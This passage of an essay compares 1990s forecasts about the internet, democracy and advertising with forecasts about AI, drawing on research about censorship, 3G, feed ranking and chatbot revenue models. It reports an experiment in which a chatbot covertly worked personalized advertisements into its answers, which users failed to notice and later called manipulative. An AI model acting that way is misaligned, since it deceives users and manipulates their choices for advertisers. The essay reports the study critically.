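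Al Gore was more careful. In March 1994 he told an ITU conference in Buenos Aires that a "global information infrastructure", a network of networks, would promote democracy by helping citizens take part in decisions. He foresaw "a new Athenian Age of democracy". But he also asked governments to encourage private investment, promote competition, regulate flexibly, give open access to anyone who supplied information, and ensure service for everyone. Gore thought that governments had to make the right choices to get a good network, but he seems to have thought that democracy would then benefit more or less automatically.

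The most famous forecast about a particular country is in Clinton's *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000). He was asking Congress to give China permanent normal trade status as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization. He said that the number of Chinese internet addresses had grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and that China would have to abolish its tariffs on information technology by 2005. He predicted that "in the new century, liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem." He acknowledged that China was trying to crack down on the internet, but drew laughter by comparing this to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

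Clinton argued that the Chinese government's crackdown on the internet proved "how real these changes are". But he would presumably have welcomed the absence of a crackdown too, so nothing the government did could have counted against his forecast. He also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand", whether anyone liked it or not.

Elsewhere he was less sure. A week earlier, in his *March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in 20 years and answered, "Of course we don't." In an April speech published by USINFO (2000), he said that liberty would spread only "in part" by cell phone and cable modem. Even in the speech with the joke, he said that WTO membership didn't guarantee political reform, but would force China to face the choice sooner and strengthen the case for the right choice.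 This is the weak form of determinism, in which China's leaders could choose but the technology and the trade would push in only one direction.

### The argument behind the forecasts

These forecasts rest on an argument with three premises:

1. The internet makes it cheap to publish and to organize.
2. Cheap publishing and organizing help citizens more than they help rulers.
3. Rulers cannot filter out the politics without losing the economic gains.

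If all three are true, a dictator has to choose between staying poor and losing control. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. Clinton described a version of it when he said China's leaders knew that opening their market risked unleashing "greater demands for freedom", but that they could not attract the investment they needed without foreign competition.

The argument that the internet would spread democracy shows at most that dictators will lose control, which may not lead to democracy. Egypt's president fell in 2011 after protests that people had organized partly on Facebook, and within three years a general had taken his place. The forecasters of the 1990s rarely discussed what would follow a dictator's fall.

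The claim about cost has held up best. Hundreds of millions of people who could never have owned a newspaper now publish, including in dictatorships. Protesting also became easier. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) cites work by Manacorda and Tesei showing that even 2G phones, which could do little more than text, made protests during economic downturns more likely across Africa between 1998 and 2012. People still disagree about the effects of making publishing and protest easier.

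### Whether rulers can filter

Barlow and Clinton both assumed that a government could block either nearly everything or nearly nothing. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) is the most detailed test of this assumption. King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They chose 85 topics and rated each in advance as highly, moderately or barely sensitive. They collected about 3.7 million posts over the first half of 2011 and drew 127,283 at random for closer analysis.

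Censors removed about 13 percent of posts overall, and the sensitivity of the topic mattered less than one would expect. They removed 24 percent of posts on highly sensitive topics, such as the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and 16 percent on barely sensitive ones, such as an online video game. King and colleagues then identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and the event behind each. The removal rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points during bursts about protests or events that seemed likely to lead to them, but it didn't rise during bursts about government policies or ordinary news.

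Whether a post attacked or defended the government made no measurable difference to whether censors removed it. They removed about 80 percent of posts on both sides in three cases involving protest or the threat of it, and about 10 percent on both sides in three policy controversies, including one about the one-child policy. They left up a tirade against the Yulin City government that claimed its officials all had mistresses, but took down a post that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's record on the housing dispute behind the bombing. They even deleted a false rumor that iodized salt protects against radiation, apparently because it had sent crowds out to buy salt.

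The Chinese government could filter very selectively. It removed most of the posts it objected to within 24 hours, and people did most of the work by reading posts. Each website employed up to 1,000 censors because the government could fine it or close it down for not complying. There were also 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors. King and colleagues describe the Chinese people as "individually free but collectively in chains." They suggest that the criticism left online is useful to the leadership because it shows which local officials are making people angry.

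Other researchers disagree with King and colleagues about what the censors target. *Dilemma of Criticism* quotes one of them, Tai, who argued in 2014 that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. King and colleagues also could not measure the effect of blocked foreign sites, banned keywords, arrests or people's decisions to keep quiet. They studied 2011, before Xi Jinping came to power, and China may allow much less criticism today. None of this supports Clinton's forecast, because both accounts describe a government that can choose what to remove.

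*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), by the same three researchers, estimates that the government also fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. The writers avoid arguing with skeptics, although people had long assumed that they argued for the party's side. The researchers explain this as an attempt to distract people. A ministry can post a comment as easily as a dissident can, and it can pay for more of them.

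China's economy has grown several times larger since 2000 even though the government filters the internet. It might have grown faster without the filters, but China's leaders could plainly bear the economic cost, partly because they allowed domestic substitutes for the foreign services they blocked. Facebook is unavailable, for example, but Chinese companies offered a close copy.

Governments without China's system face something more like the choice that Clinton described. Vesteinsson (2026) describes Iran's case in *Freedom on the Net 2026*, the latest report from Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries on 21 questions about internet freedom. In January 2026 Iran imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days while it put down protests organized partly through social media. After American and Israeli strikes in February, it cut off most of the population for about 88 days,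 the longest national shutdown that Freedom House has recorded. These shutdowns were crude censorship and must have been very expensive. But by May, Iranian telecommunications companies were offering "Internet Pro", a connection to the global internet at five times the usual price, to customers who agreed to surveillance. This let the government keep some of the internet's economic benefit while watching the people who used it.

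Russia has tried something similar. In September 2025 it introduced a list of approved services that internet providers should keep running during a shutdown, including state media and a state-owned messenger. The list has not always worked. During the restrictions around Victory Day in May 2026, people reported that even approved sites were down. Blunt censorship still harms Russia, and the government seems willing to accept that harm.

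### Who gained

The claim that the internet helps citizens more than rulers is hard to test, because countries that got online early differ in many ways from countries that got online late. Guriev and colleagues therefore compared regions within countries. They combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with maps of the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks on which people could freely browse the Web and watch videos. They then tested whether approval of the government fell more in regions where coverage grew more.

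Regions that get 3G quickly may also be changing in other ways, so the researchers ran a second test using lightning. Frequent strikes cause power surges that make mobile networks more expensive to build and maintain, and lightning has no obvious direct effect on what people think of their government. This test gave the same result. The researchers also found that 3G had no effect on confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet.

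Over the decade, 3G reached a further 39 percent of the population in the average region. This expansion lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. If the effect is proportional to coverage, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by 2.5 ÷ 0.39, or about 6.4 points. The effect is real, but too small to topple a regime by itself.

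The effect varied widely between countries. Where governments censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but did not reduce approval. Where the internet was free and the government controlled newspapers and television, approval fell by more than average. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval rose. The effect of 3G therefore depended on what governments did, which the strong form of determinism rules out. The weak form also fits the evidence poorly, because approval rose in some countries and fell in others.

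In some cases the internet did roughly what optimists such as Gore had expected. Guriev and colleagues found that people with 3G were better at noticing real corruption. When a scandal broke, or when the Panama Papers exposed the owners of secret offshore companies, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G coverage than in regions without it. They also cite a study of Malaysia, where faster internet helped to end a ruling coalition's 40-year monopoly on power, and describe the rise of Klaus Iohannis, who won Romania's presidency in 2014 on an anti-corruption platform and became known as the "Facebook President".

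Cordell (2020), writing in the *Moscow Times*, explained that the effect of 3G was particularly strong in countries like Russia, which tightly controlled traditional media but left the internet comparatively free. That effect gave such governments an obvious reason to censor the internet, and Russia has since done so. A forecaster who measured the effect correctly in 2017 and assumed it would continue would have been wrong about Russia by 2026.

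In democracies, the same loss of confidence had consequences that few optimists had in mind. Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. The decade's growth of 3G in an average region cost the governing parties 4.7 percentage points of the vote. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, but other opposition parties gained nothing. Turnout fell by about 2 points. The researchers could not determine why only populists gained. They mention false stories as one possibility, such as those that spread through WhatsApp in favor of Jair Bolsonaro during Brazil's 2018 election, but they had no data to test how much these mattered. (How platforms rank what people see is another possible cause.)

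These results help make sense of a much larger and more mixed body of research. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, collected 496 articles on digital media and politics. The articles appeared between 2001 and 2021 and cover ten political variables, according to Hertie School's *Are digital media bad for democracy*. The reviewers found that digital media were associated with more political participation and information consumption, often in autocracies and new democracies. Digital media were also associated with falling trust and growing populism and polarization, especially in established democracies.

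The review can't show that the internet is good for people who live under dictators and bad for everyone else. Many of the 496 articles report only correlations, and Hendrix notes in *Cause for concern on role of digital media in decline of democracy* that researchers have produced far more studies in the United States and Europe than in the rest of the world. The conclusion also depends on what we count as harm. The reviewers class declining political trust as likely to be bad for democracy. But if people trust a government less because they have learned online that its ministers take bribes, the internet is doing what its admirers promised, and this can happen in a democracy as well as in an autocracy.

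The broad trend has gone against the optimists. By Freedom House's count, internet freedom fell in 2026 for the sixteenth year in a row, with conditions worsening in 16 countries and improving in 8. These figures aren't closely comparable with the previous year's, because the 2026 edition covers only 38 countries, whereas Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) covered 72, of which 27 got worse and 17 better. The scores also measure how governments treat the internet rather than how the internet affects governments. In Bangladesh, which improved most in both years, online freedom increased after an uprising had removed the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. The interim government that followed used some of her methods, and more than 280 journalists were facing politicized charges in May 2026.

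Political freedom in general has done no better. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 21 percent of the world's people live in countries it rates Free, down from 46 percent two decades earlier. The number of internet users grew about sixfold over roughly the same period. Most of the fall in the share living in Free countries comes from Freedom House's 2021 decision to move India, which has almost 18 percent of the world's people, from Free to Partly Free. A decline in freedom during the internet's spread also does not show that the internet caused it. But anyone who forecast that liberty would spread along with cell phones has to explain why it declined as phones spread.

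### Critics at the time

Some people objected to the forecasts when they were new. In his 1986 essay "Mythinformation", the political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the idea that computers would make society more democratic by giving people more information. He thought that people who already had power were in the best position to use the new machines, and so would gain the most. In 1997 he named technological determinism as the central belief of the "cyberlibertarians", his term for writers in the style of *Wired*. He was right to ask who could make the best use of the technology. The example of the Chinese government supports his view, but the European elections don't, because the people in power lost votes to outsiders.

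Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two British media theorists, made a similar attack in "The Californian Ideology" (1995). They argued that the prophets of Silicon Valley combined hippie ideals of freedom with enthusiasm for markets, and reconciled the two by believing that technology would deliver both. They said this belief made it easy to forget that the American government had paid for the early internet. They also feared that telephone companies would neglect poor neighborhoods, whose residents could not afford to get online. That was a reasonable worry in 1995, but about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet.

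The Japan Times column *Who's afraid of the WTO* (2001) mocked Clinton for saying that the internet would unleash forces "that no totalitarian operation can control". It suggested that Fidel Castro must be wondering whether he should have taken Cuba into the WTO in 1995. The columnist also asked what Clinton thought China's leaders would make of his speech when they read it. The Communist Party could read the same argument Clinton was making to Congress about how the internet would weaken it.

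The most systematic of these critics were Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. Their book *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003) examined how officials, businesses and citizens used the internet in eight countries under authoritarian rule, including China, Cuba, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. They concluded that the internet did not necessarily threaten such governments, many of which were steering it to serve their own ends. That conclusion has held up far better than Clinton's joke. But Egypt's government had left the internet largely unfiltered while it controlled much of the press, and Guriev and colleagues later found that the internet does a government the most damage under those conditions. Kalathil and Boas wrote before Facebook existed, and they underestimated what people could do with the internet in a country like Egypt.

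### Claims that AI is inevitable

Forecasts about AI often make it sound like Negroponte's force of nature. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the people who expect AI to transform society into a "strong" group, who think this is certain, and a "weak" group, who think it is likely if particular conditions hold. They trace the strong view to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in 1983 that we could be surer that machines would overtake us than of how it would happen. They place Altman in the same group for a 2021 essay in which he described the future as both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". They also include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who in their reading treats technology as a single thing with a fate of its own, though he also discusses costs and incentives.

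Critics of technological determinism mainly object that nobody can establish such certainty, because it depends on beliefs about the course of history that no experiment can settle. Skeptics can make the same mistake. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of the idea of endless exponential growth, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent. He called the figure notional, but the share of Americans online passed it long ago.

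Fisher and Severini also worry that human-level AI could become inevitable largely because enough powerful people believe it is. If companies and governments think that someone is bound to build it, each has a strong reason to build it first. Clinton used the same kind of reasoning when he told Congress that other countries would take the Chinese market if America did not.

But Fisher and Severini deliberately leave aside whether the transformation will be good or bad, and a forecaster can think that nobody will stop AI without being a determinist about its effects. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the transition "both turbulent and inevitable", but in the next sentence he says it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough to handle the power that AI will give us. He may be wrong that the transition is inevitable, but he isn't repeating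 the mistake of people who assumed that the internet would spread democracy.

### What the AI forecasts claim about government and peace

Of the five essays, Andreessen's comes closest to repeating this determinism. In "Why AI Will Save the World" he forecasts that AI will reduce deaths in war, because AI advisers will help commanders and politicians make better decisions. He attaches no conditions to this forecast, which assumes that wars are bloody mainly because leaders make mistakes. He doesn't consider what happens when a leader who wants to conquer his neighbor gets good advice. But Andreessen isn't a determinist about freedom, since his argument implies that AI could serve freedom or tyranny depending on who leads its development. He says that the Chinese government sees AI as a means of controlling its population, and he thinks the greatest risk is that China will win the race to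 develop it.

Altman says much less about government. In "The Intelligence Age" he warns that unless we build enough computing infrastructure, people will fight wars over AI and it will mostly be a tool for the rich. In "The Gentle Singularity" he wants AI to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. He presents these as things people have to bring about, and neither essay forecasts that AI will spread democracy.

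Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei is optimistic about the transition, but only if AI companies and governments are candid with people and take the risks more seriously. *Machines of Loving Grace* contains the fullest forecast about democracy and discusses the internet's record directly.

Amodei recalls that American policymakers expected trade to liberalize China, and says that this "very much didn't happen". He adds that the internet may favor authoritarian rule, contrary to what people first believed. Unlike Clinton on the internet, he sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". He is worried because AI is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much better. He says that the triumph of liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely, and that people who want AI to favor it will have to fight for that.

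He does think that AI will "structurally" improve health and reduce poverty, so he is closer to determinism about medicine than about politics. He also makes a second, conditional forecast about democracy. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI by securing the supply of chips, developing the technology quickly and keeping key equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that joined it. If this works, he writes, AI "may actually structurally favor democracy everywhere". The plan would require companies like his to supply a great deal of AI, and it is the kind of race that Fisher and Severini worry about.

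Amodei gives two reasons why AI might favor democracy once democracies are in the lead. He expects people who are healthier, better educated and more secure to be less drawn to authoritarian leaders. He also thinks free information does undermine such leaders, "as long as the authoritarians can't censor it". He imagines everyone carrying an AI as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, on a service that dictators could not block or monitor.

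The evidence from 3G supports part of this argument. Uncensored information reduced confidence in governments, most of all where people had no other independent news. But it also did so in democracies, where populists benefited. An AI that is very good at organizing people against their rulers would presumably also be available to opponents of elected governments.

The condition about censorship is the larger difficulty. Barlow and Clinton wrongly assumed that rulers could not filter the internet. Amodei does not assume this, but much of his hope for people living under dictators depends on democracies building something that rulers cannot filter. He gives no probability that they will succeed, and the obstacles are not only technical. Vesteinsson reports that during the 2026 shutdown, Iranian authorities jammed the signals of Starlink, a satellite internet service that bypasses local providers.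 They also violently arrested a man they accused of having a Starlink terminal, and he died as a result.

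## Revenue models and the forecasts that left them out

Somebody would have to pay for the services that provided free information and open conversation, but many of the hopeful forecasts of the 1990s didn't mention a revenue model. A revenue model is the way a service earns money, for example by subscription, advertising or business contracts. Several of the best-known forecasters who did consider money expected readers to pay a few cents a page. If the largest services relied on advertising instead, they would have to hold people's attention, which would affect what people read and whom they heard from.

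In February 1994 *Wired* published "Is Advertising Dead?", in which Michael Schrage, a fellow at MIT's Media Lab and a columnist for *Adweek*, argued that it was not. In the extracts that Elon University collected, he called cyberspace's commercial future "inevitable" and promised "billboards along the Information Superhighway." He told readers to look past engineers such as Vinton Cerf to people like William Paley and David Sarnoff, who had built American commercial broadcasting. He thought the economics of advertising would shape the new medium more than bandwidth would. This is one of the better forecasts in the collection, though a critic who had read only the headline would count it as a failure.

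Schrage was less accurate about what the advertising would be like. He expected the values of the net to change advertising more than advertising changed the net, and he thought people would seek out advertisements they had once avoided. He also reported Negroponte's view that advertisers would stop soliciting customers and start answering customers' requests. Search advertising works a little like this, since someone who types "running shoes" has more or less asked to hear from shoe shops. But people looking at family photos on social media also see advertisements, and they haven't asked for them.

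Other people really did announce the death of advertising. Rust and Oliver (1994), in *The Death of Advertising*, wrote that mass media advertising "as we know it today is on its deathbed", and pointed to layoffs at advertising agencies and the growth of direct marketing. They were partly right, because newspapers later lost most of their advertising. But much of the money went to websites. A columnist who had forecast the end of web advertising explained his own mistake in The Irish Times' *Death of web advertising has been much exaggerated*. He had misjudged how big the advertising market was, and how easily a company like Google could point those billions at the net. (He then forecast its death again.)

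### Five cents a page

A micropayment is a payment so small that the usual cost of collecting it would exceed it. In August 1995 Jakob Nielsen, an engineer at Sun Microsystems who wrote about website design, pointed out that nobody can spend 32 cents to collect a 5-cent charge. He predicted that a credible billing service would appear "within a very short amount of time". That December Robert Metcalfe, who had developed the Ethernet networking standard, called micropayments a key to the next generation of the internet.

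In 1998, Nielsen predicted that most sites without ordinary product sales to support them would move to micropayments in less than two years. Negroponte expected an "extraordinary movement" toward them within a year, and revenues in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. *MilliCent* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) quotes both predictions, and *Micropayments* (Lesk, 2004) gives their date. The predictions were specific enough to test, and both failed outright. Nielsen and Negroponte had considered who would pay, but they got the answer wrong.

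Charging small amounts for web pages was technically feasible. Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation designed a system called MilliCent, in which a user occasionally made a larger payment to a broker and got digital tokens to spend a little at a time, so one card payment could cover hundreds of pages. Other companies tried similar ideas, and one of the pioneers, DigiCash, filed for bankruptcy in November 1998, according to *Micropayments and the Future of the Web*.

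Szabo's *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* attributed the failure to the effort of deciding whether to buy. If someone who values their time at $20 an hour takes five seconds to decide whether a page is worth 5 cents, the decision itself costs them almost 3 cents, and no improvement in billing will reduce that. The writer Clay Shirky made the same argument in 2000, and Marginal Revolution's *An argument why micropayments for Internet content will never work* (2003) repeated it. Justin Hall, a student who had worked briefly at *Wired*, had seen the difficulty in 1995, when he wrote that readers would have to judge each site against an "information budget", and that this would probably be "a punch in the stomach of a body that breathes information."

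DSHR's Blog offers the simpler explanation that publishers made the choice, and readers hated both micropayments and advertisements. Micropayments required readers to open accounts, keep them topped up and agree to each purchase, while advertising only required them to look at the page. Publishers also knew from newspapers and television that advertising worked. On this account, the engineers who spent years cutting the cost of a transaction were working on a secondary problem.

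Economy of Bits' *Marc Andreessen's Original Sin* quotes Andreessen as saying that the American internet came to depend on advertising because he and his colleagues were unable to build payments into it. A payment button in the Netscape browser might have changed this, but people didn't start buying single pages when paying online did become easy. Axios' *The micropayments mirage* (2021) found that people who make a living from newsletters, podcasts and videos rely largely on subscriptions. A subscriber makes one decision and then reads freely, which is close to the bundling that Szabo's *The Mental Accounting Barrier to Micropayments* had recommended. Szabo's explanation therefore fits the later evidence better than Andreessen's.

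A forecaster could also get the technology right but leave out the revenue model. Around 2000, Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft predicted that internet video would be as different from television as MTV was from the Milton Berle show (Karpf 2023). Karpf credits him with foreseeing the technology five years before YouTube. But by 2023, streaming services were adding advertisements and making deals to share programs with one another, which made them look much like television.

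### Warnings about attention

The economist Herbert Simon had identified the underlying scarcity in 1971, in an essay about how organizations handle information. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, he wrote, and in the same way "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the person who receives it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints his suggestion that newspaper readers work out what their paper costs them, including their reading time. Simon wanted computer systems that would absorb more information than they put out, to save managers time. Anyone who took his point in 1995 could have asked what free websites would compete for, although Simon wasn't forecasting the internet and didn't mention advertising in these passages.

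Michael Goldhaber, a former theoretical physicist, argued at a Harvard conference in January 1997 that the net couldn't have an information economy, because economies depend on what is scarce and information was abundant. In *The Attention Economy*, he forecast that people would compete for attention online and that stars would gain the most. He also told publishers not to charge for their websites, because that would reduce the attention they got. All of this holds up well.

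Goldhaber was wrong about money. He thought it would "just lose importance", as titles of nobility had, and that no one would make money from publishing on the Web. He reasoned that money can't reliably buy attention, since nobody would listen closely to a reading of the phone book even for a fee. That may be true of the phone book, but a company can attract people with something they do want to look at and then sell advertisers a place beside it. Goldhaber saw that attention would matter, but he expected it to make selling obsolete, and the largest internet companies went on to sell it.

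The most specific warning came from Brin and Page (1998), two graduate students at Stanford. Their paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a prototype called Google and included an appendix on "Advertising and Mixed Motives". One of Google's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. Brin and Page wrote that a search engine that took money for phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search, and a better search engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary. They expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs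 of the consumers", and wanted a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm."

Google began selling advertisements in 2000, but it's hard to say whether its founders' forecast came true. Google at first kept paid results visibly separate from the others, which avoided the crude form of bias, and people kept using it because they found what they wanted. Brin and Page had said that even experts would find it very difficult to detect a subtler form, in which a company slightly favors its friends in the ranking. If they were right about that, an outsider can't easily tell whether they were right about the rest. They had also foreseen the incentive clearly and then built a company that depended on it, so knowing about an incentive doesn't prevent people from acting on it.

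### From selling advertisements to ranking posts

Ethan Zuckerman helped invent the pop-up advertisement in the 1990s while working at Tripod, a company that gave people free homepages, and he apologized in 2014. He wrote in *The Atlantic*, in a passage reprinted in Digiday's *Is advertising really the Web's 'original sin'?*, that Tripod had won over its investors with a plan to sell advertising. The company that bought Tripod wanted to analyze people's homepages to target advertisements at them. In an interview for WUWM's *Pop-Up Ad Man 'Fesses To An Internet 'Sin'* (2014), Zuckerman said an arms race for investors followed. Facebook already knew an enormous amount about its users, so a new company had to promise to find out even more. He blamed the "fallen state of our Internet" on this choice of revenue model, though he said the consequence was unintentional.

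Zuckerman complained mainly about surveillance, but funding a service with advertising also affects what people see. Such a service earns roughly the number of advertisements it shows multiplied by the price of each. It can raise the price by learning more about its users, and the number by keeping them longer. A social network's users write the posts, but the network can keep people longer by choosing which posts to put first. Engagement ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply or stay longer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten such reactions, including whether a user would linger on a post for at least two minutes. Services record billions of clicks but rarely ask users whether those clicks were worthwhile.

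Suppose a service has two posts but room for only one at the top of the page. One post carefully explains a new tax, and the other accuses a politician of stealing. Each click earns the service an average of 1 cent in advertising revenue. Readers who clicked on a post rate it later, from −5 to +5, by how glad they are to have read it.

| | Explanation | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a user clicks | 5% | 12% |
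| Revenue per 1,000 users shown the post | $0.50 | $1.20 |
| Average value a reader later reports | +4 | +1 |
| Total reported value per 1,000 users | 50 × 4 = 200 | 120 × 1 = 120 |

The service earns more than twice as much when it puts the accusation first, though its users say they would be better off with the explanation first. This can happen even if nobody at the company likes accusations or knows what the posts are about.

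Advertising doesn't make this result inevitable, because satisfied readers may come back and see more advertisements. If each point of reported value brings in *w* cents later, showing the explanation once is worth 0.05 × (1 + 4*w*) cents and showing the accusation once is worth 0.12 × (1 + *w*) cents. The explanation is worth more when *w* is above 0.875. A company that measures satisfaction and finds that it earns enough will choose the same order as its users. An advertising-funded service departs from that order when satisfaction earns too little or when the company measures only clicks.

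### What changes when researchers change the feed

Milli and colleagues tested whether real rankings differ from what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of the tweets, mixed together in random order.

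Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side. Participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. This fits the example above, at least for politics, though the effects are mostly small.

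The researchers also reordered the tweets by what each participant said they wanted to see. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that asking users what they value will make conversation more civil. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of those came from the engagement ranking.

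*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar tilt after Twitter had become X. X's ranked feed contained 39.2 percent more toxic content and 32.3 percent more polarizing content than the chronological feed. The ranked feed also showed left-leaning users over 22 percent more right-leaning content than their chronological feeds did, and showed right-leaning users 17 percent less left-leaning content. The result for left-leaning users suggests that the ranking doesn't simply give people more of what they agree with.

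Advertising isn't an obvious explanation for that political tilt. The tilt existed before Elon Musk bought the company. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier study of about 2 million users, by Twitter staff and academics, in which the ranking favored right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. Advertising revenue gives a service a reason to hold people's attention, but large advertisers generally don't want to appear next to abuse, so the service also has a reason to remove some of the content that holds attention.

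The strongest reason to doubt that ranking has done much political damage is an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to move some consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. More than 20,000 people on each platform took part, for up to three months. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the ranked feeds had been showing users less of both. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

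Related experiments with Meta that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts didn't change people's attitudes either. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, suggests that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarization. If that's right, critics who say advertising causes political anger by shaping how posts are ranked are greatly overestimating its effect.

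Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) reply in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the Meta experiment switched the ranking off for people who had already used it for years. Any accounts the ranking had led them to follow would still appear in their chronological feed. So in the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the ranking on as well as off. They paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, and recorded which one each person had used before.

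Switching the ranking off changed no political attitudes, which agrees with the Meta result. But people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. They also followed more conservative accounts, and people who later left the ranked feed tended to keep following such accounts. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

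This makes the null result from Meta less reassuring, but it doesn't overturn it. The half of the experiment that found effects included only about 1,200 people, who were unusual in having chosen the chronological feed when most users kept the default. They might have been easier to influence than the others. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020.

Milli and colleagues also mention that an experiment on a few thousand people's feeds can't measure how posts would change if the whole service ranked differently. Everyone else is still writing for the old ranking, so if politicians and journalists have learned that anger gets them readers, the chronological feed will be full of anger too.

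None of these experiments changed the revenue model. The people with chronological feeds were still using an advertising-funded service, and a service that lives on subscriptions might also rank by engagement, to stop people from canceling. We have good evidence that engagement ranking holds people longer, and fair evidence that on Twitter it promoted political posts that users liked less. The claim that advertising made people more extreme is much weaker. (Whether these services have made people lonelier or less happy is a separate question.)

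### How AI companies earn money

Chatbot companies use several revenue models at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell monthly subscriptions, and they also sell businesses access to their models, usually priced by how much text the model reads and writes. Advertising came later. In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and considered advertising a last resort. But in January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription. Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, had already said it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts it showed them.

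Each revenue model rewards something different. With a fixed-price subscription, the company gains when people renew but not when they talk for hours, because every answer adds to its computing bill. When a business pays by the amount of text, the company earns more from wordy answers, but the business can compare the bill with the work done. With advertising, a longer conversation gives the company more places to put advertisements and more information about what the user might buy. This is the incentive Zuckerman described, and people tell chatbots things they would never have put on a Tripod homepage.

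In its announcement, OpenAI promised that advertisements would be labeled and kept separate from ChatGPT's answers, that they would not influence those answers, and that the company would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. If it keeps those promises, it will avoid both the bias that Brin and Page described and the incentive to rank by engagement. But such bias, which Brin and Page said in 1998 was hard to detect in a search engine, is even harder to detect in a chatbot. Two people who type the same search can compare their results, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and there is no neutral version to compare it with.

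*GenAI Advertising* (2024), an experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues, suggests that users wouldn't notice if a company did mix advertisements into a chatbot's answers. The advertisements were personalized product recommendations worked into the answers. Each of the 179 participants used a version of the chatbot with no advertisements, unlabeled ones or labeled ones. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabeled ones more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they called it manipulative and intrusive. OpenAI has said it won't mix advertisements into answers, so the experiment doesn't describe ChatGPT. But it shows that a company might miss the harm if it judges quality by whether users like the answers, as companies ordinarily do.

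### Flattery without advertisers

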